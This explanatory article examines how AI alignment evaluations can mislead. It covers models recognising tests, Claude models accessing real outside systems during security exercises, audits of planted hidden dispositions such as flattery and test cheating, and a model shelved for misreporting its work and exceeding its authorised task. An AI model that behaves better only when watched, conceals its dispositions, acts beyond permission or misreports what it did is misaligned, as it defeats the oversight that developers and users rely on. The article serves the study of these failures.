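| Adversarial audit | The situations are new and can run over several turns | An auditor who looked in the wrong place, or recognition of the audit |

A general shift in behavior could produce a good result on all three checks. For example, a model that turns down more work will make fewer false claims about its work, so developers also have to check that it is still useful.

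### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness can make a correction look much better than it is. In a hypothetical example, a model misreports its work in 20% of tasks. Training lowers this rate to 2% when the model classifies a task as a test, and leaves it at 20% otherwise. The model classifies 90% of tests and 10% of real tasks as tests. Misreporting therefore falls to 3.8% in tests but only to 18.2% in real tasks.

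misreporting in tests = 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

misreporting in use = 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.2%

The developer would see misreporting fall by about four-fifths, while users would see it fall by less than a tenth.

Tests can also make models look worse than they are in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, on which OpenAI relies. Hsu and Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models' written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 57 to 84% of test cases, but in only 5 to 24% of real ones.

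The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. They respected the warning in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, perhaps because they took the warning itself for a trick. But the guesses were not randomly assigned, and a prominent warning could make a model more likely both to guess the purpose and to respect the warning. Researchers could test whether the guess itself matters by telling randomly chosen copies of a model what the test measures, as Mummolo and Peterson did with people. Hsu and Arnesen also caution that they could match test cases with real ones only approximately.

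Evaluation awareness in a model resembles a demand effect in people, and a wrong guess about the test's purpose can push the answer in the wrong direction. Unlike a therapist with a patient, investigators can rerun a copy of the model with one detail changed, read its reasoning and examine its activations.

Training may teach a model to recognise tests. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned increasingly about grading and oversight during some of their reinforcement learning. That training was meant to improve their abilities, but the increase appeared in alignment tests and games as well as in ability tests. Patients may learn what clinicians want to hear, but they don't go through huge numbers of scored exercises first. According to Infobae, OpenAI also says that a test setting one generation of models treats as real may look artificial to the next, for instance because a simulated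 tool gives inconsistent replies.

A model's alignment scores and its awareness of being tested can rise together. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 5 improved on its predecessor on most measures of alignment, but also mentioned being in a test significantly more often. Developers cannot tell from the scores alone how much of the improvement depends on the model recognizing that it is being tested. Counting these mentions helps only partly, because evaluation awareness does not always appear in a model's written reasoning, as Anthropic says of Claude Mythos 5.

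### Restarting a model with different evidence

Copying a model is most useful when researchers want to know which belief an action depends on. They can restart the model from a point in a recorded task, change one piece of evidence, and see whether its next step changes. Anthropic did this after finding that several Claude models had gained access to real outside systems during security exercises. The company had first reported that the models seemed to believe the systems were part of a simulation, because some had repeatedly written this in their reasoning. It later said it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on the models' own statements.

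One of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, had identified its target as a real company. When Anthropic questioned it at various points in the task, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to use the company's system. Anthropic then varied the evidence on both questions.

| Evidence added | How often the model acted on the company's system |
|---|---|
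| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Evidence about permission made a large difference, while more evidence that the company was real made almost none, as one would expect of a model that had already accepted that it was real. The notice is more informative than the operator's note, because a model might obey the note whatever it believed about permission. But the model easily gave up its belief that it had permission. When Anthropic asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that it had none.

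Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, but making it clearer that it wasn't did not meaningfully change its behavior. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs without the earlier part of the task, were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer, which is the kind of audience effect that investigators look for in people. Analysis of the activations was consistent with these results, though Anthropic calls this evidence weak.

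### Automated researchers and ten failures

To judge in advance whether a correction will hold, developers need tests that played no part in making it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used such tests in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, published in August. Their automated researchers were programs based on Claude Opus 4.8. Each program read the literature, proposed a way of training a small open-weight model, trained it for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. Five programs worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on each of ten alignment failures, which included deception, sycophancy, hallucination and concealing uncertainty.

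For each failure, three to five public benchmarks provided the score. On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which multiplies the shares and takes a root. If a method closes 0.8 of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 0.53, but the geometric mean is zero. A method therefore could not score well by fixing the behaviour in one familiar kind of test and leaving it unchanged elsewhere.

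Chen and colleagues gave the programs the names of these benchmarks but not the questions, and held out a further benchmark without telling the programs about it. On the held-out benchmark, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods for the remaining tests, so the cleanest evidence comes from Petri, an auditing program that holds conversations of one, three or five turns with the model. The chosen methods did better than no training on almost every failure and conversation length, and they also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

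These results make it unlikely that the improvement came from rehearsing particular questions. That was a real risk, though, because the improvement did not carry over when the programs optimised a single benchmark. Evaluation awareness is harder to rule out, since a Petri conversation is also a test. In separate runs on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that raised evaluation awareness or made the model refuse harmless requests. But the programs in those runs optimised the Petri score itself, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent check.

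In the main study, Chen and colleagues looked for side effects by testing general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. They rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these lay entirely below the original model's. This rule can miss a noticeable loss. On a 200-question test, a fall from 70% to 60% would pass because the intervals, about 64–76% and 53–67%, overlap. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may have harmed abilities they did not measure. They also did not check whether the corrections survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which would be a version of the later-training test.

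The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic says the programs closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. But the humans had up to eight hours to submit an idea and never saw a score, while the programs could revise theirs repeatedly. The programs' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 methods all truly closed 50% of the gap, and scoring errors had a standard deviation of 5 points, the luckiest would score about 63%. Luck of that size would not produce a 65-point lead, but the chance to revise might. Chen and colleagues decline to treat this as a direct comparison. A fairer one would give the humans their scores and let them try again.

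In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 2,400 training examples to correct all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The model trained on them scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The 65% is probably somewhat too high, because Sonnet 5 had already tried more than 50 solutions against the same audit.

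### Dispositions that a model does not admit

Chen and colleagues knew which failure they were looking for, but a developer also needs to know whether the model has other bad dispositions, including any that the correction introduced. It is hard to measure how often audits of real models miss such dispositions, because nobody knows which ones the models have. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by planting dispositions in models and measuring how often an auditor found them.

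Researchers made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 dispositions. Some versions flattered every user. Others gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, or invented citations about AI safety. Half had learned their disposition from synthetic documents describing it, and half from conversations demonstrating it. Further training then made all of them less likely to admit to it. An auditing program based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and ended every investigation with ten guesses about the model's disposition. Another language model judged whether any of the ten was right.

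| What the auditor could do | Investigations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Hold ordinary conversations | 35.5% |
| Also see many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |
| Also see many messages the model wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Also see many replies whose opening words were fixed in advance | 51.6% |
| Also push the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Having the model write the user's messages exposed its favouritism towards Anthropic, because it kept generating users who said they worked there. Pushing the activations towards honesty hindered the audit, because models then often produced false confessions, which the auditor wasted time investigating. The auditor also did not always follow up good evidence. In a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool detected activity related to the format of programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about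 coding.

How a model acquired its disposition mattered at least as much as the tools. The average success rate across all tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group, which had learned from documents, to 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stricter training against confessing. If a developer's training leaves a disposition in place but teaches the model not to mention it, an audit may well miss it.

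How reassuring a clean audit should be depends on these rates. Suppose a disposition has a 50% chance of remaining, and the auditor never reports one that isn't there.

| Chance of finding a disposition that is there | Chance that it remains after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 22% | 44% |
| 58% | 30% |
| 87% | 12% |

The best tool succeeded 87% of the time on the easiest group. For the hardest group, an audit that found nothing would hardly change the odds.

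Real auditors could do better or worse than this. A developer who has just trained against deception knows to look for deception, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that confirming a suspicion is much easier than coming up with one. But the scoring was generous, since it did not penalize the auditor for nine wrong guesses. Every model also had something planted in it, so the benchmark gives a hit rate but no false-alarm rate. A disposition from narrow fine-tuning may also leave traces that one from ordinary training would not. Several members of the team work at Anthropic, but the team released the models and the auditor, so outsiders can check the results.

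### Release decisions in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some internal tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was difficult to balance the two. A correction for laziness may have made the model more persistent in general, including when it should have stopped to ask.

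This is OpenAI's own finding, and the press accounts rely largely on what Jain told The Wall Street Journal. The finding is still more credible than a favourable one would be, because the company gave up a product launch over it. The tests may exaggerate the problem, as the test of respecting warnings apparently did, but they are unlikely to have missed it.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI planned to keep the same underlying model, look for the cause, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. If that training resembles the tests the model failed, the model could learn to pass them without behaving differently elsewhere. To check for this, OpenAI would need new tests, ideally written by people who had not seen the training tasks.

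A favourable assessment can miss serious misalignment, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5. In the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model, Anthropic rated Mythos 5 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.8 on alignment and ahead of most earlier Claude models. After the security exercises, it wrote that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution.

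The tests had also not settled which of two versions of the model to release. Anthropic had trained one version on impossible tasks, rewarding it for accepting failure. The version trained without those tasks scored slightly worse on alignment, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found this second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake.

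A later experiment supports that view. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its reinforcement learning and continued the training with more tasks of this kind. It then measured biased reasoning, a tendency to read the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The midway copy averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1, and the copy with the extra tasks 2.8. The last two both started from the midway copy, so comparing them gives much better evidence about the training than comparing different models would. But Anthropic had built the scenarios to bring out biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and other existing models. If it kept the scenarios where Mythos 5 did badly, almost any other version would look somewhat better on them.

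Test recognition is also a problem with newer models. In a simulated security exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated. The exercise therefore cannot show whether they would refrain in a real setting or convince themselves that it was simulated too.

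Using a model sometimes reveals failures that tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added monitoring of whole tasks before restoring limited access. The new tests can show whether those failures recur, but they provide little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

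Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies that made the models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low, and in the same paragraph that external testing agreed with its findings. But that testing covered how well the model can do AI research, so the conclusion about misalignment is Anthropic's own. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigate the security exercises with access to transcripts and staff. METR could therefore examine runs that Anthropic did not publish.
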